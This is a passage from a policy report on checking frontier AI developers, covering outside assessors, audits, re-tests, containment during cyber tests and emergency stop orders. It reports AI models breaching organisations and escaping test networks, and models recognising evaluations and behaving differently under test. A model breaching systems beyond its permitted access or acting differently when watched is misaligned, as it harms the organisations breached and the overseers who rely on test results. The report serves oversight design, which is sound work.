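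Illinois's SB 315 also provides for outside audits. OpenAI's blueprint names it as one of three state laws Congress should build on, and proposes an annual audit of each large developer's compliance with its framework, its internal controls and its governance. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit is very similar. But the FRONTIER Act would preempt SB 315's audits, and if it did so on enactment, developers could go up to a year without having to undergo either audit. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of the same danger in OpenAI's plan, under which Congress could preempt state law before the federal replacement worked. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

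### What it costs an assessor to be strict

Banning fees that depend on the result removes only the most direct conflict of interest. An assessor that writes a critical report can still lose the next contract, and nothing in the FRONTIER Act's section on IVOs stops Cedar from replacing an assessor it finds too strict.

Suppose an IVO earns the same profit from each of four clients and expects one of them, Cedar, to leave if it writes a critical report. That report would cost it a quarter of its profit. A lenient report would cost it all its profit if the Commerce Department found out and revoked its licence. If the IVO cared only about money, it would be lenient whenever the chance of losing its licence was below 25%, or 1/*n* with *n* equally profitable clients. If Cedar were its only client, it would gain from leniency unless it was certain to lose its licence, since losing Cedar would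 also cost it all its profit.

Only a handful of developers are likely to be in the very large tier, so many IVOs could have only one or two clients. Some might have other business they could lose, and many assessors care about their reputations and about preventing catastrophe. Even so, the calculation suggests that revoking licences will work least well in the small market the bill would create.

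The IVO would face few other consequences, because the bill makes it immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO whose carelessness contributed to $5 billion in property damage couldn't be sued for it. Some protection is justified, because few firms could insure themselves against such a loss, and without protection there might be no IVOs. But immunity makes it more important for the department to know when an IVO has done poor work.

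The Institute for Security and Technology suggests rotating assessors and having someone other than the developer select them. American law already requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to rotate after five years, though the firm can stay. Rotating the partner wouldn't help much here, because the firm would still want the next contract. A better rule would be to appoint each IVO for one non-renewable term of perhaps five years and require the department's consent before a developer could dismiss it early. The IVO would then not risk losing future fees from that developer by writing a critical report.

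The licensing rules also require an IVO to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not just of its client. It is hard to see how an IVO could do so if AI developers provide all its income. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on funding and conflicts of interest, and could either interpret "independence" loosely or find another way to fund IVOs.

### The auditors of Gujarat

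The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

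Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated some of the pollution readings, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, whereas repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%, which implies a rate of roughly 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

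Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely pollution varied among plants), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Honest reports seem to have mattered to the plants because the regulator could act on them.

The AI proposals adopt some of the remedies, though mostly as suggestions.

| Remedy in Gujarat | Closest AI proposal |
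|---|---|
| Random assignment | Anthropic suggests it for highly rated evaluators, particularly in high-stakes cases |
| Payment from a central pool | Anthropic suggests government money or a common industry fund |
| Repeat readings | The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department order another assessment to check an earlier one |
| Extra pay for accuracy | None; the threat of losing a licence is the nearest equivalent |

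CNA's account of Anthropic's draft bill mentions neither random assignment nor a common fund, and it says the bill would allow developers to pay evaluators directly. Anthropic's June framework is therefore closer to the Gujarat reforms than its draft bill appears to be.

The trial tested the remedies together, so we can't tell from it which had the most effect. It also concerned something easy to measure. An engineer can take a second reading at a chimney, but two honest IVOs could disagree about whether Cedar's benefits outweigh its risks. The evidence from Gujarat applies best to narrow factual findings, such as how many hours a team spent attacking a model and whether it succeeded. For those findings, random assignment and pooled pay look like an inexpensive safeguard. A fund for five developers would be simple to run. Each developer would pay a share, and the Commerce Department would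 choose assessors by lot from those with the right expertise and pay them from the fund.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of its certification work to the companies it regulates. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees checked the company's designs against federal rules on the agency's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

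One of the aircraft they worked on was the 737 MAX, to which Boeing had added software that could push the nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees with FAA duties knew about this test and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39% of the employees with FAA duties who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that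 FAA engineers hadn't fully understood the software, partly because Boeing had made it more powerful during development without giving them complete information about the change.

An IVO would be a separate company, so its staff wouldn't depend on the developer for their salaries and promotions. It would also report directly to the Commerce Department. Both are improvements on the Boeing arrangement. But an IVO could still miss a crucial test result, because the FRONTIER Act gives it access to records "upon request". If Cedar's engineers saw a model do something alarming in an internal test, the IVO might not know to ask about it. The bill punishes material omissions in the developer's response to an IVO report, but it doesn't clearly require the developer to volunteer bad results before then. A duty to disclose any result that could change the assessment, within a few days and without being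 asked, would have addressed the worst failure in the Boeing case.

The department also needs enough experts of its own to recognise a poor report. In December 2020 Congress responded to the crashes by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees to whom it delegates work, and to give them direct contact with its own specialists. Congress also prohibited the company from interfering with those employees. The Commerce Department could copy these rules by approving the lead assessor for each developer and assigning that person a technical contact at CAISI. The contact would then hear about disputes while they were still going on, rather than reading a softened account months later.

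Delegation didn't cause every failure, since government assessors can give in to a powerful company too. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical staff on some safety questions after Boeing objected.

### How many assessors are there?

No official count exists of organisations able to assess a frontier developer, partly because there are no agreed qualifications for doing so. The Institute for Security and Technology says that a pool of qualified auditors doesn't meaningfully exist, and Anthropic accepts that a mature system of independent evaluation hasn't yet developed. The best-known private testers mostly specialise, and none of their specialisms is enough to judge a whole company. METR studies how well models carry out long tasks by themselves, Apollo Research looks for deception, Irregular tests their hacking ability, and SecureBio works on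 biological risks.

The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment, so a firm with experience of auditing governance could bring in specialists for each danger. The firm would remain responsible for the whole assessment, and its subcontractors would have to follow the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. Subcontracting is probably the quickest way to build an assessor from existing organisations. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent.

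A law also has to specify how thorough an assessment should be. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside auditing, proposed four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The first resembles the best current practice, in which testers examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At each higher level, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they would check continuously, and thoroughly enough to catch a company that was trying to deceive them, which might be sufficient to verify a treaty between rival countries. AVERI suggested the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

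These levels would be useful in a statute because "independent assessment" could otherwise mean as little as two weeks of prompting a chatbot. An IVO with unredacted records and access to staff should be able to go beyond the first level. But Congress shouldn't require the fourth level yet, because the methods for it are largely undeveloped.

The Institute for Security and Technology asks why the government should build a private market for testing and audit when there are only about five frontier developers. It compares the plans with FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, which uses private assessors because there are too many services for officials to check. The FAA had a similar reason to delegate. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself.

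The numbers for AI are much smaller. Suppose a thorough assessment takes eight specialists three months, and each of five developers needs two a year. The total is 240 months of work, or 20 people working full time. That is a fifth of the technical staff that UK AISI reported in 2025. A private market would need at least as many people, and if three IVOs shared the work, each would need its own managers and secure computers. Government assessors could also use classified information more easily, and wouldn't need to win another contract.

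There are two good replies. First, the work could grow, because developers release many versions of their models and use others internally. The Institute itself thinks a mixture of public and private assessors would be reasonable. Second, government assessors may be less independent of politics than private ones. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and made it suspend its best models in June. A company in that position might reasonably prefer a private assessor to one whose superiors answer to the president.

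A mix of government testing and private auditing seems best for a first law. CAISI could lead the assessments that need classified knowledge, mainly of weapons and advanced cyberattacks, while private auditors check whether companies have followed their frameworks. These audits need fewer rare skills, so an adequate market for them could develop sooner.

### Keeping models contained during outside tests

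More private testing means more organisations will handle dangerous models. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, had produced a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. In August Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations. If a law had required such tests before release, this halt would have left Anthropic unable to release new models or forced the government to waive the tests.

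Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators with privileged access, for example to versions of a model whose safeguards the developer has removed or reduced, to protect models in proportion to the damage that misuse could do. California's agency will have to consider lapses in cybersecurity when it decides whether to suspend an IVO. The FRONTIER Act is weaker, because it lets a developer impose security rules on an IVO if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but not to keep the model contained. The permitted reasons for imposing rules on the annual auditor also include public safety and national security, even though the auditor is much less likely to run a cyberattack. Congress should extend this longer list to IVOs.

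Evaluators need to contain the model as well as protect it from theft, because in these incidents the danger came from the model itself. Before a cyber test, the evaluator should disconnect the test network from the internet and confirm that it is disconnected. If the test needs some outside connection, the evaluator should allow only a fixed list of addresses. Someone with the power to stop the test should watch it, and the evaluator should keep complete logs to find out afterwards what the model reached.

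An IVO should also have to report a model's escape within 24 hours, both to the developer and to any organisation the model has broken into. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a loss of control, but that period starts only once the developer learns of it. An IVO running a test on its own computers might know days earlier, and the bill sets no specific deadline for it to tell either party. A 24-hour deadline would be easy to check and would place almost no burden on an honest evaluator.

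Small evaluators may struggle to build facilities this secure. CAISI could run a shared test site and let licensed assessors use it, which would also mean fewer places hold copies of the models. But an accident or a backlog at the site would affect every developer, so the government would need at least one spare site.

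## How an agency checks that the tests were done and the results are true

Even with good outside assessors, most of what an agency knows about a model will come from documents that its developer wrote. Suppose Cedar reports that a team attacked its new model for 200 hours and found no reliable way past the safeguards. That claim could mislead the agency if the team never did the work, if it found a way past and Cedar left that out, if the team was weak, or if it attacked a different version of the model.

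In 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned, recommended a policy of "trust but verify". SB 53 relies mainly on trust. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An agency has several other checks it can use, some of which cost almost nothing.

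### Signatures, records and unredacted copies

The cheapest check is a statement signed by a named officer of the company. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies have had to personally certify their companies' financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. An officer who has signed can't easily claim later not to have known about a problem, and so has a reason to look for problems before signing. A signature is most useful against omissions, provided the officer certifies that the report lists every relevant test, including those with bad results. It doesn't prevent honest mistakes, since an officer can sincerely certify a weak test.

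The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires signatures from the lead auditor and the IVO's lead partner, but not from anyone at the developer. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that requires someone at the developer to sign too.

Test records cost slightly more. A developer would have to keep the prompts, the model's outputs, the tools and settings, the scoring software and a log of each tester's hours. An official could then discover that a claimed test had no records, or that Cedar had made 12 attempts and reported 300. Records can't reveal that an important test was never planned, and a determined company could forge them. Forgery would be harder if the developer had to file a digital fingerprint of the records on the day of the test, because any later edit would change the fingerprint.

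The bill's retention rules mostly cover reports. A large developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Cedar and its IVO must also keep the material supporting each IVO assessment for five years. But Birch, which has no IVO, has no clear duty to keep the raw results of its own tests.

An unredacted filing lets officials see what the developer removed from the public version. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the annual audit can't replace this filing, because it doesn't cover whether the public report is complete. The FRONTIER Act would make developers send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, but its section on audits gives the department only a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Officials who think a developer has redacted too much of an IVO's report can ask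 the department to review the redactions within 30 days, but the bill has no such procedure for a developer's own report on a new model.

Drug trials show how much a complete filing can reveal. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA with what medical journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, only three were published as negative results, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and 22 weren't published. The researchers could find the missing trials because the companies had registered them. An AI agency would similarly need Cedar's test plan before the tests began. Otherwise, a bad result that Cedar left out of both the public report and the confidential filing would stay hidden.

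### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell an agency about things that were never written down, such as a manager's order to repeat a test until the model passed. They are most useful against deliberate falsification, which usually involves several people. They can't report problems nobody noticed, and they may keep quiet about the ones they know of, as did the Boeing employees who knew about the alarming simulator test.

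SB 53 forbids retaliation against some employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires anonymous internal reporting channels. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group it protects. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who helped train a model and happened to see a worrying result may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but a developer that runs a poor test and publishes an honest account of it might not be breaking the law.

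The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. It would create a confidential channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. An employee could presumably use it, but the bill wouldn't stop Cedar from firing that employee. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, proposed protections for AI whistleblowers in a separate bill in 2025.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has a more practical system. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox where insiders can report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. The follow-up questions help because a first tip rarely contains enough detail to act on.

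### Incident reports and SB 53's first year

An incident can expose a false test result. If Cedar reports that a model can't get out of a test network and the model then gets out, officials know that the test or the report was flawed. This check comes late, and it works only if the developer notices the incident and must by law report it.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says that a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The best-known AI accident of the law's first year, the Hugging Face breach, hurt nobody. *California's first AI safety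 law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the breach didn't meet the reporting threshold. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered it, because its definition doesn't require an injury.

No official public count exists yet of the incidents developers have reported. California will publish anonymised annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports from 2027, according to ObjectSecurity, a software security company. The best available evidence comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by then but had told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegation, and most of the incidents may have been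 minor. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI also had an early warning. By 26 May its models had used a software flaw to reach the open internet during testing, and an internal team noticed (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). If SB 53 had covered near misses, OpenAI would have had to report this to the state within 15 days, by 10 June, about a month before the agents' attack began around 9 July. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. In August it asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

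A duty to report every near miss could swamp officials, because testers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving. Near misses are also hard to define well. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. For AI, a narrow rule might be enough at first, requiring the developer to report whenever a model reaches a computer system outside its test environment without permission. This rule would have covered the events of May, and an engineer could usually tell from the network logs whether it applied.

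### Random re-tests

In a random re-test, the agency chooses some of a developer's results and repeats the tests. Re-tests can expose invented results, faulty scoring software and scores that depended heavily on luck, but they miss dangers that neither the developer nor the agency thought to test for.

Suppose Cedar files 40 test results and officials repeat four of the tests at random. If Cedar has falsified ten results, the officials have about a 70% chance of picking at least one of them. If it has falsified only one, the chance is 10%. A company may need to falsify only the result that matters most, so officials should always repeat the few most important tests, along with a random selection of the others.

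The agency also needs to allow for chance. If a model completes 20 of 100 hacking tasks in Cedar's test and 26 in the agency's, Cedar hasn't necessarily lied, since two honest tests of the same model could easily differ by that much. If the model completed 60 in the agency's test, the difference would need an explanation.

The FRONTIER Act's extra IVO assessments are a version of this check, but the Commerce Department could order them only for very large developers like Cedar. It could ask the same IVO to check its own work, although a different IVO would be more likely to find a mistake.

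### How the United States checks its cars

The United States has used a similar system for motor-vehicle safety since the 1960s. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without prior approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA buys a sample of new vehicles from dealers and has laboratories test them. If a vehicle fails, NHTSA can investigate, and the manufacturer may have to notify owners and repair the vehicles free of charge.

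This system is light because the agency doesn't have to test every model, and enforceable because manufacturers can't know which ones it will test. The agency also buys the cars from dealers, so manufacturers can't supply specially prepared ones. The standards help too, because they are supposed to be objective enough that two laboratories running the same crash test get the same result.

An AI version of this system would work differently for models that customers use on the developer's servers than for models whose weights they can download.

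| | Cars | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agency gets a sample | Buys one from a dealer | Opens an ordinary account | Downloads the weights |
| What the sample shows | The whole product | What customers can get past the safeguards | The model's abilities, including after alteration |
| How fast the product spreads | Over months or years of sales | To every customer within hours | To anyone, within hours |
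| How the maker corrects a fault | Owners bring cars in for repair, though many don't | The developer changes or withdraws the model for everyone | The developer can't recall the copies |

Buying a sample works well for checking safeguards. An official with an ordinary account could attack a hosted model as a criminal would, and the developer wouldn't know to prepare. But the agency would need the developer's help to measure what the model can do without its safeguards. It wouldn't need that help with open-weight models, which it could download and run itself. CAISI did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published its evaluation in September 2025.

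Withdrawing a hosted model is easier than recalling a million cars, but cars reach buyers gradually, so a fault usually harms a few people before most buyers have theirs. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of people on its first day, so it may cause harm before the agency has finished its test. Developers could reduce this risk by releasing hosted models to a small group first, while the agency tests the same version. The agency would have to re-test open-weight models before the weights are published.

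NHTSA's tests can also miss faults they weren't designed to detect, which would probably be a problem for AI tests too. In February 2014, General Motors began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Its engineers had known about problems with the switch for about a decade, and the standard tests didn't check for that fault. An agency that tests only against set standards needs complaints, incident reports and whistleblowers to find dangers the standards don't cover.

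### Random inspections and targeted ones

An inspection is the most expensive check, because officials have to read records, question staff and perhaps test the model on the company's own computers. Inspectors can find things a company has deliberately hidden, but they need some idea where to look, so an agency has to decide whether to inspect at random or follow its suspicions.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied this choice in a second trial with Gujarat's pollution regulator, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The trial covered 960 plants. The regulator roughly doubled the number of inspections in a randomly chosen group and picked at random which of those plants got the extra visits. Officials continued to decide which of the other plants to inspect.

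The extra visits improved compliance only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on random visits than on visits that officials had chosen. The officials had concentrated on the plants they thought were dirtiest, some of which could expect ten visits a year, while half of all plants got less than one. Using a model fitted to the results, the researchers estimated that the officials' chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. But they found that officials had poor information about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

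An AI agency should therefore spend most of its inspection budget following up suspicions, and use the cheaper checks to make those suspicions more accurate. A missing log, a tip from an employee or a re-test with bad results would each justify a visit. A few random inspections are still useful because they can catch a company that has learned to avoid suspicion. With only about five large developers, the agency could also afford to visit each at least once a year, so the harder choice would be which models and tests to examine.

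The FRONTIER Act would rely on IVOs to inspect developers and test models, rather than give the Commerce Department a general power to do so itself. If officials suspected that Birch had falsified a test, they could read its reports or ask the attorney general to sue, but they couldn't order an IVO to investigate. Letting the department order an assessment of any large developer would add little burden, because it would do so only when it had a reason.

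### The European Commission's first requests

The Commission has had stronger powers since August. Its AI Office can request information, examine models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These powers are meant to be used in stages. The AI Office first asks a company for information, and the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the office can evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Act lets it appoint independent experts to do so and obtain access to the model, including its source code.

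The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. One set asked about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that these requests went to leading developers, whom she didn't name (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data.

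By mid-September the Commission was also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models without relying on what developers said about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each received two requests for information about their models' break-ins. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November and was still studying them in December. Citing Bloomberg, it adds that the Commission expects to open a formal investigation in December or January. The companies might argue that the incidents happened during research,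 which the AI Act partly exempts, but the Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development.

The Commission has therefore mostly asked questions. Replies about incidents that were already public came three months after the first requests, which is slow compared with the pace of new releases. The requests could still have some effect before any investigation opens, because a company has to commit to an account that officials can later compare with its records.

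### When the tested version isn't the released one

All these checks can succeed and still give the wrong answer if the test doesn't match reality. The simplest mismatch is between the model tested and the model released. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and it came second. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Only a leaderboard ranking was at stake, but a developer could make the same substitution in a safety test, deliberately or by accident. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, while outside testers work on an earlier copy.

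To show that it released the same model it tested, Cedar could file a fingerprint of each version's weights. If the fingerprints matched, the weights would be identical. A mismatch wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, because even compressing a model to make it cheaper to run changes the fingerprint, but Cedar would then have to explain the change and repeat the most important tests. The fingerprint doesn't cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model, so officials should also send some of the original test questions through an ordinary customer account. If the tested version gave dangerous answers to five questions in 500 and the customer version to 40, the customer version probably has weaker safeguards.

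The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a developer's report on a new model to identify the version that the testers used. Without that information, officials would struggle to check whether the developer had substituted a different version.

### When testers have too little access or time

A second mismatch comes from tests that don't bring out everything a model can do. When METR published its results for OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it warned that it had tested the model for a relatively short time with simple software tools, and that it expected higher scores with more effort. A less careful tester could have published the same scores without the warning, and readers would have taken them as the model's limit.

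The paper checks cannot detect this problem, because the test happened and the results are accurate. To detect it, an agency has to repeat the test with more effort. If Cedar's team gets a model to complete 12% of a set of hacking tasks, and CAISI gets 13% with twice the time and better tools, Cedar's test was probably adequate. If CAISI gets 30%, the test was too weak, and the true limit may be higher than 30%. An agency could repeat one or two tests per model and require a fuller evaluation when the score rises sharply.

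The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to describe in their reports any limits on their access. Congress could extend this duty to every outside tester a developer relies on and require the developer to publish the list.

### When the model recognises a test

The last mismatch is the hardest to detect, because the model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Anthropic reported the same year that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model's output sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested, and that the model misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed this recognition. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that training could greatly reduce deceptive behaviour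 in tests, but that some of the improvement might have come from models recognising the tests.

By February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had concluded that models were more commonly telling the difference between testing and real use. That month Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. The model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's behaviour without substantial further work. A law that requires an outside evaluation before release should therefore let the evaluator report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, and specify what happens next.

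This problem mostly affects reassuring results, because a model that succeeds at a dangerous task has shown that it can do it, whether or not it recognised the test. A model that recognises a test might behave well for that reason, or even do worse than it could on a test of its abilities. Officials should therefore give less weight to a clean result on loss of control than to a clean result from people attacking the safeguards.

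Volkswagen's emissions fraud is the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test, although in that case engineers had designed it to cheat. About 11 million of the company's diesel cars worldwide had software that used signs such as steering, speed and the length of the drive to recognise an official laboratory test. The emissions controls worked fully during the test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

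Unlike car safety, emissions require government approval before sale in the United States, and Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed the tests. The fraud came to light because the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, asked engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on real roads with portable equipment. Their results, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another up to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met the standard. Even an honest laboratory would have passed the Volkswagens again if it had repeated the original test.

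The equivalent for AI is to check how a model behaves in real use. Developers already monitor their services for misuse, so a law could require them to report how often models attempt forbidden actions when used by customers and inside the company, and to compare those rates with the test results. If a model never tried to evade its controls in 10,000 test tasks but did so 30 times in 10,000 ordinary ones, the test predicted its behavior poorly. Customers' conversations are private, so the developer could report totals while an auditor checked a sample under strict confidentiality. Open-weight models are harder to monitor because they mostly run on other people's computers.

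After the road tests, Volkswagen spent more than a year offering other explanations for the results, and carried out a recall that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the fraud in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without a convincing answer. Officials enforcing a light-touch AI law might find a similar discrepancy, but they couldn't respond by withholding approval.

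## Who can stop a release, and on what finding

If a developer does not need approval to release a model, an official who learned that the model was dangerous would need a separate power to stop the release. American proposals differ on who should hold that power, what the holder would have to show, how long a stop could last and how the developer could challenge it.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they must show | How long the stop lasts | How the developer can challenge it |
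|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days provisionally, then 90 days at a time | A hearing in the department, then a federal court in Washington |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Not yet public | Presumably an ordinary appeal |
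| Senate draft, September 2026 | Undecided | That the model is unsafe, by a standard still under negotiation | Undecided | A federal court |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Congress, through a standing ban | That the developer isn't taking part in federal testing | Until the developer takes part | Presumably an ordinary lawsuit |

The text of the Senate version was never published. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, the negotiators wanted a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. They also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but hadn't settled how much power it would have. Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might also get the power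 to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test its products. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes the main dispute as being about who runs the safety tests.

Officials would find it much easier to justify blocking a model under a reasonable-care standard than under the FRONTIER Act, because they would only have to show that the developer had skipped a sensible precaution. But they would also have a lot of discretion, since nobody has defined "reasonable" in this context.

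The Hawley-Blumenthal bill bars a developer from deploying an advanced AI system unless the developer takes part in the Energy Department's testing programme. The ban doesn't require a finding of danger. An official could prove a breach by showing that a developer had refused to hand over its model. The ban would do less to stop a developer that cooperated fully but whose model tested badly, unless the department made a satisfactory result a condition of taking part.

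Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security act only after an incident, and only after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. That could limit the damage from a system already in use, but it wouldn't stop a developer from launching a dangerous model.

### How an emergency order works

Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. A narrower order, which would do less harm if the Secretary were wrong, could cover only some users, uses or means of access, or apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. If Cedar's model was dangerous only in biology, the Secretary could let Cedar launch it with biology answers blocked but forbid Cedar to publish the weights.

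Every stop begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order lapses after at most 45 days. To continue the stop, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal requires a new finding.

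The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary or an officer the Secretary appoints would run the hearing, so the department would be judging its own decision. Until the order is final, courts can hear only constitutional objections to the law or to the Secretary's authority under it. After that, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this standard mostly ask whether the agency considered the evidence and explained itself, and don't decide the technical question afresh.

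Congress would get a copy of each order within three days. The public might learn of a stop much later, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

Under the rule on technical evidence, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding only if the department has already published methods relevant to that finding. This gives the department a reason not to publish methods, because without them it would have less work to do before stopping a model. Congress could remove that incentive by requiring an assessment for every final order.

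### A finding five days before launch

Suppose Cedar plans to launch a model on 20 May. On 15 May its IVO finds that the model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon, and that they couldn't get this help from public sources. The IVO concludes at once that the risk is imminent. If everyone then took as long as the bill allows, and the Secretary acted the day before launch, the timetable would be:

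| Date | Step |
|---|---|
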